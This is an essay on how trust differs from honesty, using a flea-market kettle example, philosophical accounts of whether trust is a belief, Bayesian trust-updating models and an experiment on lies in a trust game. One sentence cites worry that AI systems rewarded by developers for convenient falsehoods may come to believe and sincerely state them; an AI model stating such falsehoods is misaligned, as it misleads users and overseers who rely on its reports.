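# Trust and Honesty: What One Person Believes and What Another Person Does

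## What separates trust from honesty

Trust is an attitude towards another person. The truster depends on that person, usually about a particular matter, and risks betrayal. Honesty in talk is a property of speakers and what they say. An honest speaker says what she believes and does not mislead. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists often write about trust and honesty together, since most people would like to trust honest people and avoid dishonest ones. But trust is the listener's attitude, so she can trust a dishonest speaker or distrust an honest one.

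*Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015), a paper on the logic of trust, gives an example from a flea market. A buyer wants a used electrical appliance, but the market has no facilities for checking it. The trader tells her that he believes it works. She may trust his honesty but not his judgement about the appliance, and turn it down because she notices damage that suggests a fault.

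### Four cases at the stall

Suppose the appliance is a kettle, and the seller boiled water in it that morning. He honestly says he believes it works, and the buyer trusts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust "well-grounded" when the trusted person is trustworthy, and "justified" when it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence. The buyer's trust is well-grounded, but it would not be justified if she trusted the seller only because he had a pleasant face.

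If the seller instead knows that the heating element has burnt out, but says the same words in the same easy tone, he is lying. The buyer has the same evidence and attitude as before, so if her trust was justified then, it is justified now. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave an example of such trust from finance in her March 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, but their trust did not make him honest, and he stole the money.

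A seller can be honest and still not be trusted. If another trader swindled the buyer last month and she has decided that all traders are dishonest, she misses out on a working kettle. Her suspicion also affects the seller. *Trust* (Simpson, 2023) illustrates this with a case about directions. A stranger sincerely and correctly tells you the way to the station. You thank her, then ask the person beside her the same question. It is hard not to see the second question as a slight on the first woman, though she has done nothing to deserve it. O'Neill's own example of misplaced mistrust is that some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles. That example fits less well, since a parent could misjudge a vaccine without thinking any doctor a liar.

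The last combination is a suspicious buyer and a lying seller. She is right to walk away, but her distrust may have nothing to do with his dishonesty. If she distrusts him only because of last month's swindle, she would have walked away from the honest seller too, and her judgment is correct by luck. She may instead have caught him hiding the scorched base with his thumb, in which case she distrusts him because he is dishonest.

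A buyer may trust or distrust a seller whether or not he is honest, so neither her trust nor his honesty implies the other. Honesty may still often cause trust, and trust may often be decent evidence of honesty, as it would be if the buyer had dealt with the seller for twenty years.

The four cases leave out a buyer who has formed no view of the seller. Distrust is more than the absence of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as fairly uncontroversial that a person can neither trust nor distrust someone, but cannot do both at once about the same matter. Declining to rely on someone is also different from distrusting them, since a shopper may pass the stall only because she already owns a kettle.

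### Attitudes, properties and some definitions

The same encyclopedia entry describes trustworthiness as "a property not an attitude". Trust is the buyer's attitude toward the seller, while trustworthiness and honesty are properties the seller may or may not have.

Trust is also narrower than reliance. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will happen, as when you count on an alarm clock to ring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of a chair and the weather. If the chair gives way, you may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. You can also rely on people without trusting them. The same article retells the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, so that you get into the habit of eating the leftovers. You rely on her, but she has promised you nothing,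 so you have no grievance on the day she brings less. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Hawley's answer is a commitment by the other person, while Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped much of the later debate, looked to their goodwill.

The other terms all describe the person being trusted and are easy to confuse. Here is how each applies to the kettle example.

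| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on the supposition that something will happen | The buyer throws out her old kettle, counting on the new one to boil |
| Trustworthiness | Being competent and willing to do what one is trusted to do | The seller can tell a sound kettle from a bad one, and will tell you which it is |
| Honesty | Saying what one believes without misleading | He says that it works, and adds that it sometimes trips the fuse |
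| Sincerity | Saying only what one believes, true or not | He says that it works and thinks so, but the element failed an hour ago |
| Truthfulness | Saying what is in fact true, believed or not | He thinks it is broken and says that it works, and it does work |
| Credibility | Having a true belief about the matter | A repairer is right about the kettle, whatever he chooses to tell you |

A sincere statement can be false and an insincere one can be true, as the table shows. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for AI systems, and it applies equally well to traders. A truthful statement matches the world, and an honest one, in the paper's narrower use of the word, matches what the speaker believes. Plugging the kettle in at home tests whether the seller's statement was true, but not whether he believed it. A buyer who treated it as a test of honesty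 would misjudge both an honest seller who was mistaken and a liar whose statement happened to be true.

Credibility is the remaining link, between what the speaker believes and what is true. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, call it competence, while Pearce and Uridia call it credibility. The second term is more convenient because competence already has a broader meaning in the definition of trustworthiness. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a patient who trusts her doctor's ability to diagnose cancer but suspects that he wants to shield her from bad news. If he tells her she has no cancer, she will not believe it, because she doubts his sincerity despite trusting his competence. This is the reverse of the flea-market case. When a speaker is both sincere and credible on some matter, what he says about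 it is true, because he says only what he believes and his beliefs about it are true. A listener who trusts only his sincerity can therefore conclude that he believes his claim, and one who also trusts his credibility can conclude that the claim is true.

Honesty requires more than sincerity, even in conversation. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, use an old example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary, whom he has just started seeing, whether she has met her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true and she believes it, but she went on a date with him the night before. Most people would call her answer dishonest even though it is sincere and truthful, which is why the working definition includes the words "without misleading". In ordinary usage, dishonesty also includes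 breaking promises, cheating at games and stealing, none of which need involve saying anything. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues start from this wider range and tie honest acts to the objective reasons they give others for trust. Theirs is a rival account, but it still does not make honesty depend on whether anyone actually trusts.

Trustworthiness also requires more than honesty in the working sense. A seller can be perfectly honest and still be unable to give useful advice about kettles.

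### Three questions inside one summary

Comparing trust with honesty involves three questions: whose state makes a claim of trust or honesty true, what the claim is based on, and what can change it. Saying that trust is belief-based and can change, while honesty is evidence-based and can be checked, is partly right, but it combines these questions, which have different answers.

Whether the buyer trusts the seller is a fact about the buyer, while whether the seller is honest is a fact about the seller, namely what he believes, what he says, and whether he is using what he says to mislead her. This part of the summary is sound, and it has practical consequences. O'Neill separates the question of who is trusted from the question of who is trustworthy, and complains that public debate is mostly about the former. A 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK found that 90% of respondents generally trusted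 doctors to tell the truth, and 18% trusted journalists to. These figures describe the respondents, and one would have to study doctors to learn how often doctors tell the truth. O'Neill compares the slide from trust to trustworthiness with advertisements claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and replies that they "jolly well can".

Trust and honesty differ in whose belief matters and what that belief is about. The word "belief" alone does not distinguish them well, because the seller's honesty also depends on a belief, his own about the kettle. If anything, belief has a firmer place in the definition of honesty than in that of trust, since philosophers dispute whether trust is a belief at all.

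Much trust rests on evidence, and the summary's more serious mistake is to make it sound like something people have without any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Russell Hardin held that someone who trusts rationally makes a rough estimate of whether the other person will prove trustworthy and corrects it as new evidence comes in. O'Neill also thinks that we need evidence of people's honesty, competence and reliability to place trust well. Simpson's main thesis is that trust should *normally* follow the evidence. His main exception is Bishop Myriel in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, just released from the prison hulks, repays a night's shelter by stealing the bishop's silver. When the gendarmes drag him back, Myriel denies that there was any theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and reminds him of his promise to become an honest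 man, which Valjean never made. Simpson insists that the evidence is clear in this case. Valjean is plainly not honest, and Myriel trusts him anyway. So trust can go against the evidence, and may be admirable when it does. But a buyer who ignores the scorch marks when choosing a kettle is simply careless in her trust.

Honesty, meanwhile, is not grounded on evidence at all. The seller does not need evidence of his own honesty in order to be honest, and he would be no less so if nobody ever found out. What rests on evidence is somebody's *verdict* that he is honest. That verdict is a belief, and it is the buyer's. The summary therefore sets the buyer's trust against the seller's honesty and then, without notice, swaps the honesty for a judgement about it. Once the swap is undone, evidence turns up on the buyer's side both times, supporting her trust and supporting her verdict. (How much evidence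 she can get is another matter, since the belief she would most like to inspect is in the seller's head.)

New evidence is one of the things that can change trust, but someone who trusts her brother not to harm anyone will tend to resist evidence that he has. The honesty of a statement changes when the speaker's belief does. Suppose that at eleven the seller tells customers he believes the kettle is sound, and he does believe it. At noon, the friend who sold it to him tells him it leaks. If he says the same sentence at one o'clock, he is lying, although neither the kettle nor the customers have changed. A speaker under pressure to say something false may also come to believe it, and so become sincere again without changing what he says. Evans and colleagues worry about this in AI systems that developers reward for convenient falsehoods and check only for a match between statement and belief.

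Trust can sometimes help change a person's character over time. Richard Holton, another philosopher of trust, describes a shopkeeper who employs a man convicted of petty theft to work the till. She cannot be sure that he will leave the money alone, but she knows that he will never get back into ordinary life if everyone judges him by his record. If her trust works as she hopes, it helps to make him honest, even though she had no good evidence of his honesty when she gave him the job. Her trust and his honesty are still distinct, since he might equally have emptied the till on his first day.

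Later evidence can end a listener's trust in a speaker, but it can't make an honest statement dishonest. Suppose a buyer takes her kettle home, plugs it in, and it blows the fuse. She may immediately stop trusting the seller, but the fault doesn't change whether he was honest with her at the stall. She can't tell whether he was from the blown fuse alone, because he might have been as surprised as she is.

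## Whether trust is a belief

In Richard Holton's example, a shopkeeper employs a convicted thief to work the till, although she can't be sure he won't steal. Holton thinks she can decide to trust him anyway. Other philosophers would say that she trusts him only as far as she believes he will be honest, and that beyond that point she is taking a chance for his sake. They hold a *doxastic* account of trust (from the Greek word for belief), on which trust is, or always includes, a belief about the trusted person. People can't believe something merely because believing it would be useful. So if trust is a belief, the shopkeeper can't trust her new employee merely because he needs the chance.

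### Trust as confidence in someone

Suppose you and a friend agree to meet for dinner. Later you hear that all her other friends are going to her favourite restaurant to celebrate a promotion. You doubt she will keep the appointment, but you decide to go, and she turns up. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, points out that if you tell her this, your doubt will bother her more than your decision will impress her. You trusted her more than if you had stayed at home, but you did not fully trust her. If she had stood you up several times before, people might well say that you "decided to trust" her. Hieronymi thinks they would say so only because, with that record, nobody could reasonably expect more of you.

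Hieronymi builds on such cases to defend what she calls a purist's notion of trust. You trust someone to do something to the extent that you believe, in a trusting way, that she will do it. If you hand over something valuable in spite of your doubts, you are *entrusting* it to her, which is different from trusting her, though most real cases mix the two. To test the idea, Hieronymi compares two versions of a case in which I tell you a secret. In the first, I tell you because I am sure you will keep it. In the second, I have doubts, but I tell you because I think friends should trust each other. You give the secret away both times, in the same circumstances. Hieronymi thinks you betray me more in the first version, because you also break my faith in you, whereas in the second I can console myself that I never fully believed you would keep quiet. Not everyone will share this reaction, since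 a person who silenced her doubts for the sake of a friendship might feel more bitter than one who had no doubts.

The belief also has to be of the right kind. A confidence trickster may be certain that you will behave kindly without trusting you. Nor do I trust you if I work out from your record how often you are right and then treat what you say like a reading from a good thermometer. Hieronymi's proposal, which she calls "admittedly very sketchy", starts from what people expect of themselves. If I intend to go to a lecture at noon, I expect to be there because I have reasons to go, such as that the speaker is a friend, and not because I predict it from facts about my psychology. Someone who trusts you similarly bases her expectation on your reasons, above all that she is counting on you. She takes for granted that you are competent and well disposed.

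She argues that usefulness is no reason for trust, because to believe something is to have settled the question of whether it is true. Suppose you wonder whether a new colleague will finish a report on time. The colleague's past work bears on that question, and if it convinces you, you thereby believe that she will finish. The fact that your team would run more smoothly if you trusted her bears on a different question, whether trusting her would be a good thing. If that fact convinces you, you believe that trusting her would be useful. You may also wish you trusted her, or give her the report in the hope of coming to trust her, but you don't yet trust her. So the more you need such reasons to hand over the report, the less you trust her. The LessWrong forum post *on trust* treats a friend's factual claims similarly. Its author asks "what do I in fact believe" about the claim and the friend,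 and finds nothing further to decide.

On Katherine Hawley's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, you trust someone with a task if you believe that she is committed to it and you rely on her to follow through. The commitment may be implicit or even unwelcome, and it need not be made to you. If your daughter's friend has promised to drive her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it. The colleague with the spare lunches has made no such commitment, so you only rely on her.

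For Hawley, distrust starts from the same belief as trust, that the other person has a commitment to do something. Two customers may both believe that a builder is committed to finishing by Friday, but one relies on him and books the removal van, while the other won't count on him. Since trust and distrust share this belief and differ in reliance, Hawley's is a much weaker doxastic account than Hieronymi's. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for any account that gives reliance this role, since people rely on things for practical reasons, while trust does not seem to respond to practical reasons.

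Critics have also attacked the required belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Kirton's case of an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and he trusted the rescuers to ignore the rule. They followed it, and he felt betrayed. He seems to have trusted them to break a commitment. Hawley might answer that rescuers also have a commitment to save whoever is in most danger, but if every decent expectation counts as a commitment, calling something a commitment no longer explains much. Jason D'Cruz gives a counterexample about distrust, in which a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it would be odd to say he distrusts them.

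### Trusting in spite of doubt

Holton's main example against the doxastic account is an exercise from drama classes. You stand in a circle of people with your eyes shut while they spin you round, and then you let yourself fall backwards for them to catch. Just before you fall, it feels as though you are deciding whether to trust them, and Holton thinks you are. In his view, you can decide to trust them even if you are very unsure that they will catch you, but you can't trust them to catch you while believing that they won't. He takes trust to be reliance from what he calls the participant stance, in which you treat people as responsible for what they do and are ready to feel betrayed if they fail you.

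Hieronymi replies that two people might fall in the same way in different states of mind. One asks herself whether she trusts the group and finds that she believes they will catch her. She may still be afraid, but she regards the fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark, and reminds herself that people play this game all the time. The other can't decide whether he trusts the group. He considers his fear reasonable, and he falls because he thinks it will be good for the group. In Hieronymi's terms, she trusts the group fully and he entrusts his body to them.

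She adds that when trusting someone consists in believing her, there is no act like his fall to perform. A friend who is accused of a serious mistake and says she is innocent wants you to believe her, and acting as if you did would only be giving her the benefit of the doubt. Holton thinks that you could decide to trust her to speak sincerely and knowledgeably, and come to believe her as a result. But then you would know that your belief came from a decision you made for the sake of the friendship, and that nothing bearing on her innocence supported it. A reasonable person who noticed this would lose the belief. This is a good argument against Holton's treatment of what people say, but it doesn't apply to the drama class, where the truster has something to do besides believe.

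Victoria McGeer gives the example of parents who leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house or the family car, believing that she may well abuse their trust but hoping that it will make her more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. On the doxastic account, the parents don't fully trust their daughter, and Hieronymi would say that she could fairly complain about that. McGeer thinks almost the reverse, that trust is more substantial when the available evidence does not support it. Hope sustains this trust, and a daughter who sees what her parents hope for may try to live up to it.

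Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, defends the doxastic account by examining what such parents think. If they expect their trust to do her good, they presumably believe that she means well, has some moral sense and cares about being counted on. They therefore already believe her trustworthy to a degree, and may trust her to the same degree. Keren then changes the example so that the person really is reliable. Mr Barnes is a faithful husband, but Mrs Barnes has always suspected him. After counselling she behaves as a trusting wife would and even feels optimistic about him, but she still believes that her doubts are justified. If he found out, he could complain that she doesn't really trust him, and she could hardly answer that she trusts him but has grave doubts about his trustworthiness.

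Mr Barnes has a grievance that the teenager may lack. Hieronymi notes that someone may welcome your willingness to take a risk on her if she finds your doubts reasonable, but may resent it as high-handed if she finds them unreasonable. A girl who wrecked the kitchen last time her parents went away knows why they are worried, and may well feel trusted. Her feeling trusted doesn't show that her parents are confident in her, and McGeer never said that they were. To that extent the two sides disagree about how strictly to use the word "trust", and Hieronymi grants that her notion refines the ordinary one. Most philosophers take openness to betrayal as a mark of trust, which slightly favours Hieronymi's view, because parents who half expected another wrecked kitchen will be disappointed to find one, but "betrayed" seems too strong.

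### The friend accused of embezzlement

Suppose that a friend distributes money to the needy, and somebody accuses her of embezzling it. If you trust her, you will tend to disbelieve the accusation. Judith Baker observed in 1987 that you won't reach this conclusion by weighing the evidence of her honesty against the evidence of her guilt. You may know nothing about the accounts. By contrast, someone who dismisses a pamphlet claiming that the earth is flat has plenty of evidence against it.

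Karen Jones thinks that this makes trust resemble an emotion. When you are angry with your mother, you notice whatever justifies the anger and overlook the rest until the anger subsides. In an influential 1996 account, Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. This optimism is a way of seeing the person that tends to produce beliefs but is not itself a belief. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust quotes Jones's warning that such optimism leads to "selective interpretation", so that the truth may lie "outside one's gaze". Jones later came to think that optimism is typical of trust but not present in every case. In 2019, though, she still held that only an account based on feeling could explain how trust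 and distrust create the grounds that sustain them.

If trust is such an outlook, your reaction to the accusation is no surprise. But trust could still be a belief, because beliefs can resist evidence too. A buyer convinced that all traders are crooks will take a trader's friendliness as part of the trick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Baker among the opponents of the doxastic account, but according to Keren she argued that we should rethink the standards of rationality for beliefs, not that trust isn't a belief.

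Keren also doubts that the comparison with emotion fits. Suppose you are afraid of a small dog. The fear may make you forget your many harmless meetings with him, but when someone reminds you of them, you won't cite the fear as a reason to disregard them. Parents who hear that their child cried while with the babysitter may well say that they trust her and would rather not dwell on it. They treat their trust as a reason to set the evidence aside. Trust also often doesn't survive examination, whereas fear usually does. Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not endure an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy.

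Keren proposes instead that trust is a belief that gives you a reason to filter the evidence. He borrows the idea of a preemptive reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, from Joseph Raz's work on authority. An officer's order gives a soldier a reason to march, and also a reason to set aside his own opinion about whether marching is wise. Similarly, if you believe your friend is honest, you have a reason to expect the money to reach the needy and a further reason not to guard against her stealing it, whether by going through her books or by brooding on the rumours. This accounts for your resistance to the accusation. It also accounts for Baier's fragile plant, since someone who keeps re-examining her grounds for trust is no longer acting on her reason not to re-examine them.

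Keren argues that when you trust a friend, your reason for dropping precautions has to come from what you believe about that friend. In Keren's example, Captain Jones orders his sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The sergeant obeys and drops his precautions, but he doesn't trust Smith, because his reason for dropping them is the captain's order. Keren concludes that trust always includes a belief that the other person is trustworthy, and that it also requires acting on the reason this belief gives you.

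One worry about this filter is that your belief in your friend's honesty entitles you to ignore the accusation, which is itself evidence about her honesty. If the belief could exclude all such evidence, an embezzler's friends would go on trusting her whatever she was shown to have done. Keren can answer that trust comes in degrees, that a person who trusts only partly stays partly open to evidence, and that the strength of the belief affects which precautions it rules out. A reason to ignore gossip about your friend need not be a reason to ignore a bank statement showing the money in her account. But then how far the filter should reach is a question about evidence, which you can't settle by trusting her.

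Hieronymi explains the resistance differently. She suggests that a trusting belief rests on your friend's reasons for being honest and only indirectly on your friend's record, so she expects the belief to respond to ordinary evidence in unusual ways. She says this suggestion needs more work. Keren rejects it because he thinks the truster's belief can rest on evidence like any other belief.

On the whole, the case of the accused friend is evidence against the simplest doxastic account, on which trusting her is just expecting her to hand the money over, but not against the claim that trust includes a belief. Distrust is a better example for Jones's purposes, because it can persist in someone who has come to believe that the other person is trustworthy. If so, distrust can't simply be the belief that someone is untrustworthy. Keren can accept this, since he doesn't say that believing someone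 trustworthy is enough for trusting her.

### Whether all trust resists evidence

Some trust is easily lost. If a stranger's directions don't match the street signs, you soon ask somebody else. In 2022, Daniel McKaughan and Daniel Howard-Snyder used this kind of case to distinguish trust from faith. They argued that faith is necessarily resilient, meaning that a person who has it is disposed to keep relying on someone despite challenges such as contrary evidence. On their view, trust can be resilient but doesn't have to be.

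Fischer (2024) thinks, in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, that resilience may be essential to trust, to a degree that depends on how strong the trust is and how much is at stake. If you trust a stranger's directions a little, you will keep following them past a junction or two that don't quite fit the description. The stakes matter because you might trust a friend with most of your secrets and still be alarmed by a small sign that she is about to reveal the most sensitive one. In Fischer's example, which uses invented numbers, trust with a strength of 0.8 is highly resilient in matters whose importance to you is between 0.4 and 0.6, and barely resilient in a matter whose importance is 0.8.

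Fischer also objects to the choice of examples. McKaughan and Howard-Snyder looked at trusting a person to do a particular thing, such as give directions. She thinks resilience is easier to see when people trust each other outright, as spouses and old friends do. The more a relationship matters, the stronger the evidence people may demand before they give up on each other.

The proportionality claim is hard to refute, because whenever trust collapses quickly, one can say that it was weak or that the stakes were high. It also does little to distinguish trust from belief, since people generally need more evidence to abandon a firm belief than a tentative one. Fischer's point about relationships is more telling. If you would want stronger proof against your sister than against a stranger whom you thought equally honest, your estimate of their honesty can't explain the difference. You value your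 sister, and that affects how you treat the evidence. A purely doxastic account can't explain this, though Keren's and Jones's accounts both might.

### Good evidence and good ends

Standing by an accused friend may be reasonable in one way and unreasonable in another. Trust is rational in a *truth-directed* way when the truster has good reason to think the other person is trustworthy, and in an *end-directed* way when trusting serves a worthwhile purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emergency room patient who may know nothing about the physicians, but trusting them keeps her calm when she has little control over what happens. It might also be rational to trust your brother, whatever the evidence about his character, because a loving relationship with him depends on it.

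Whether end-directed rationality applies to trust depends partly on what trust is. Hieronymi's argument about usefulness implies that the patient's wish to stay calm can't be her reason for trusting the physicians. At most it is a reason to try to bring trust about, perhaps by asking a nurse about the physicians' experience. Keren, who also thinks that trust requires belief, is more permissive. In his example, a young man trusts his first love to be faithful. The evidence may not justify his belief in her, but if their love can't flourish without it, Keren thinks his trust may still be rational, all things considered. He compares the young man to a cancer patient who would improve his chances by believing, against the evidence, that he will survive.

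Keren and Hieronymi disagree less than they seem to, because Keren is judging whether it is good overall for the young man to trust, while Hieronymi is asking on what grounds he could. The young man might have excellent reasons to be glad that he trusts her, but he couldn't come to trust her by reflecting on them. If he noticed that he had no other reasons, his trust would be at risk.

McGeer argues that the parents' trust can be rational in the truth-directed way, and she doesn't rest her defence on the good it may do. Her reason is that being trusted may make the teenager trustworthy. If their daughter is likely to respond well to being trusted, the parents' own trust helps give them a reason to expect her to look after the house. But McGeer's parents hope for more responsible behaviour "in the fullness of time", and evidence that trust will improve their daughter by next year is not evidence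 that the house will be intact on Sunday night. If they have grounds for believing that she will respond well this weekend, Keren can count that belief as part of their trust. If they have grounds only for the longer-term hope, leaving her the keys may still be sensible, but the case for doing it this weekend rests on the good it will do her.

### What "belief-based" can mean

If someone called the shopkeeper's trust "belief-based", each of these philosophers would understand the description differently. For Hieronymi it would be almost literally true. The shopkeeper trusts the man on her till exactly as far as she believes, in the trusting way, that he will leave the money alone, and wanting to help him adds nothing to her trust. Keren would agree that she needs to believe he is trustworthy, but would add that she must let the belief stop her from taking precautions. If she believes he is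 trustworthy but still films him in case he steals, she doesn't really trust him. On Hawley's account, she needs to believe that he has a commitment not to steal, a belief shared by a neighbour who thinks she is a fool for hiring him.

For Holton, the shopkeeper can trust her employee from the first morning without believing that he will be honest, as long as she doesn't believe he will steal. McGeer thinks her trust can rest on hope for what he may become. On Jones's account, the shopkeeper's optimism comes first and shapes what she then believes when the till is ten pounds short.

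Jones has also questioned how much the word "belief" explains. In a *Response to Nancy Daukas* (2012), she recalls that when she began working on the emotions, belief seemed easy by contrast, something she could take as given. As she thought more about the emotions, she became less sure that she knew what belief was.

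## How trust rises and falls

People usually trust a speaker more after finding that what she said was true, and less after finding that it was false. Computer scientists who design online marketplaces use a simple model in which trust is an estimate of how likely someone's next report is to be good. They revise the estimate each time they learn how a report turned out. Holton and Jones would deny that such an estimate is trust, and Keren would say it is at most the belief part of trust. But you can use the model to calculate how much a given record should change that belief, and compare the result with what people do.

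### Three observers and one record

Suppose a flea-market trader told ten customers that the appliances he was selling them worked. Nine of the appliances worked and one didn't. Three people hear about all ten sales: a newcomer with no opinion of traders, an old friend who thinks well of him, and the buyer whom another trader swindled last month.

Each observer is unsure of x, the share of the trader's reports that are true in the long run, so they spread their confidence over all the values from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this spread. It has two settings, a and b, and gives each value of x a weight proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. Its average, a/(a + b), is the observer's estimate of x. The newcomer starts from Beta(1, 1), which weights every value of x equally and has an average of 0.5. The friend starts from Beta(8, 2), with an average of 0.8, and the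 swindled buyer from Beta(2, 8), with an average of 0.2. These starting distributions are their priors, the opinions they hold before hearing about the ten appliances.

If the trader's long-run share is x, each report has a chance x of being good and 1 − x of being bad. Using Bayes's rule, an observer multiplies the weight on each value of x by the chance of the report given that value. A good report therefore multiplies the weights by x, which adds one to a, and a bad report multiplies them by 1 − x, which adds one to b. After r good reports and s bad ones, the estimate is (a + r)/(a + b + r + s). For the newcomer, that is 10/12, or 0.83.

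| Observer | Prior | Estimate before | After 9 good reports out of 10 | After 90 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Old friend | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Swindled buyer | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The friend's estimate hardly moves, because the record is close to what he expected. The swindled buyer's estimate rises the most, but after ten reports it is still close to even odds, and she would need forty more good reports in a row to reach the friend's 0.85. Her prior may still be reasonable. It matches the opinion the newcomer would hold after one good report and seven bad ones, and she may have formed it from real experience with other traders. If she made a mistake, it was counting those traders' reports as if they were this trader's.

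A long record eventually outweighs the priors, as the last column shows, and makes the estimate harder to shift. If one trader has given one good report out of two and another has given 100 out of 200, the newcomer's estimate for each is 0.5. One more good report raises the estimate to 0.6 for the trader with the short record, but only to 0.502 for the other. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, therefore keep a second number, *certainty*, alongside the estimate. It measures how far the distribution has moved from the flat one that represents no knowledge. Certainty is 0 with no evidence, 0.25 after one bad report and 0.99 after a hundred bad ones. For the same number of reports, it is lower when they are mixed than when they all agree.

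Research on robots suggests that people start with different levels of trust, but that the robot's record usually matters more. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and others of 69 studies with 7,769 participants. The robot's performance was the strongest predictor of people's trust in it. Their general tendency to trust predicted it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22.

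### Letting old evidence fade

In the basic model, the other party has a single fixed probability of behaving well, an assumption that ElSalamouny et al. (2009) spell out, so the order of the reports doesn't matter. Five bad reports from a year ago count exactly as much as five from this week.

Giving old and new reports equal weight is a poor way to keep track of someone who may change. Suppose the trader gives twenty good reports and then five bad ones. The newcomer's estimate falls only from 0.95 to 0.78, so even after five false reports in a row, she would put the odds that his next report is good at better than three to one. The usual remedy is *discounting*, in which every older report loses a fixed share of its weight each time a new one comes in. If older reports keep 80% of their weight at each step and the prior keeps its full weight, the same five bad reports lower the newcomer's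 estimate from 0.86 to 0.38. Discounting also helps a speaker who has become honest, because his old falsehoods lose weight in the same way.

But discounting also loses good evidence. At 80%, all the remembered reports never weigh more than five fresh ones, so the newcomer's estimate can't rise above 0.86 even if the trader has been right a thousand times in a row. Discounting also makes her overreact to slips. A single bad report after twenty good ones lowers her estimate from 0.86 to 0.71, whereas without discounting it would fall from 0.95 to 0.91. The more changeable the speaker is, the faster the observer should forget, but she often doesn't know how changeable the speaker is.

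Programmers have generally chosen the rate of forgetting by hand, but Wang and colleagues set it from the evidence. In their method, the observer treats her own record of someone's past behaviour as if it were another informant, and checks how well it predicts what that person does now. She keeps giving the old evidence weight while its predictions are good, and relies more on recent experience when they start to fail. In simulations, this gave accurate estimates even for agents that changed their behaviour often.

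### When only one of them changes

The observer's estimate depends on her prior, the reports she has heard about and how fast she forgets. The speaker's honesty is not an input. As the newcomer hears about the ten appliances one by one, her estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.83, though the trader's honesty may not have changed.

The reverse can happen as well. Suppose that after the tenth sale the trader decides to start lying, and he tells an eleventh customer that a kettle works when he believes the element has burnt out. He is now dishonest, but all three observers' estimates are where they were, and they will stay there until somebody plugs the kettle in and word gets round. If the trader turns out to be wrong about the element and the kettle boils, his lie goes down as a good report, and the newcomer's estimate rises to 0.85. (A false report, equally, may be an honest mistake, and the model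 counts it as bad all the same.)

A speaker can also become more honest without anyone trusting him more. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2025) studied people who signed an oath to be honest before communicating with others who knew less than they did. The oath had a significant effect on those who signed it. But knowing that someone had signed was neither necessary nor sufficient for the other players to trust them. Those players relied on their own experience.

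Trust and honesty can both change within an afternoon. When a speaker becomes more or less honest and the listener hasn't yet found out, the listener's trust no longer matches the speaker's honesty.

### Trust after a lie

In the Beta model, a false report counts as one more bad outcome, and enough good outcomes will outweigh it. People may treat lies differently. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether a lie does lasting damage to trust that selfish behaviour alone doesn't do.

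The 262 participants, nearly all aged 22 or younger, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they took to be the same partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was fictitious and was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they had kept their money, so everyone saw the same behaviour.

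Only the messages differed between participants. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false message, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you". Before the third round, participants received an apology, a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on, both, or neither.

The lies worked at first. Among participants who received no promise or apology, those who had been lied to were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round 2 than those who had met with selfishness but no lies. The groups were level in round 3. After that, the undeceived participants recovered their trust quickly while the deceived ones lagged behind, and by round 6 the deceived participants were 36 points less likely to pass. A promise raised the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 points among undeceived participants, but by only about 7 points among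 deceived ones. By round 6, undeceived participants who had received no promise had almost caught up with those who had received one. The apology made no significant difference to either group.

Lying would also have lowered a real partner's earnings. On average across the different messages, a partner who followed the script would have earned about $43 over the first six rounds without the lies and $40 with them. The lies brought in extra money in the first two rounds, but the loss of trust cost the partner more than that over the next four.

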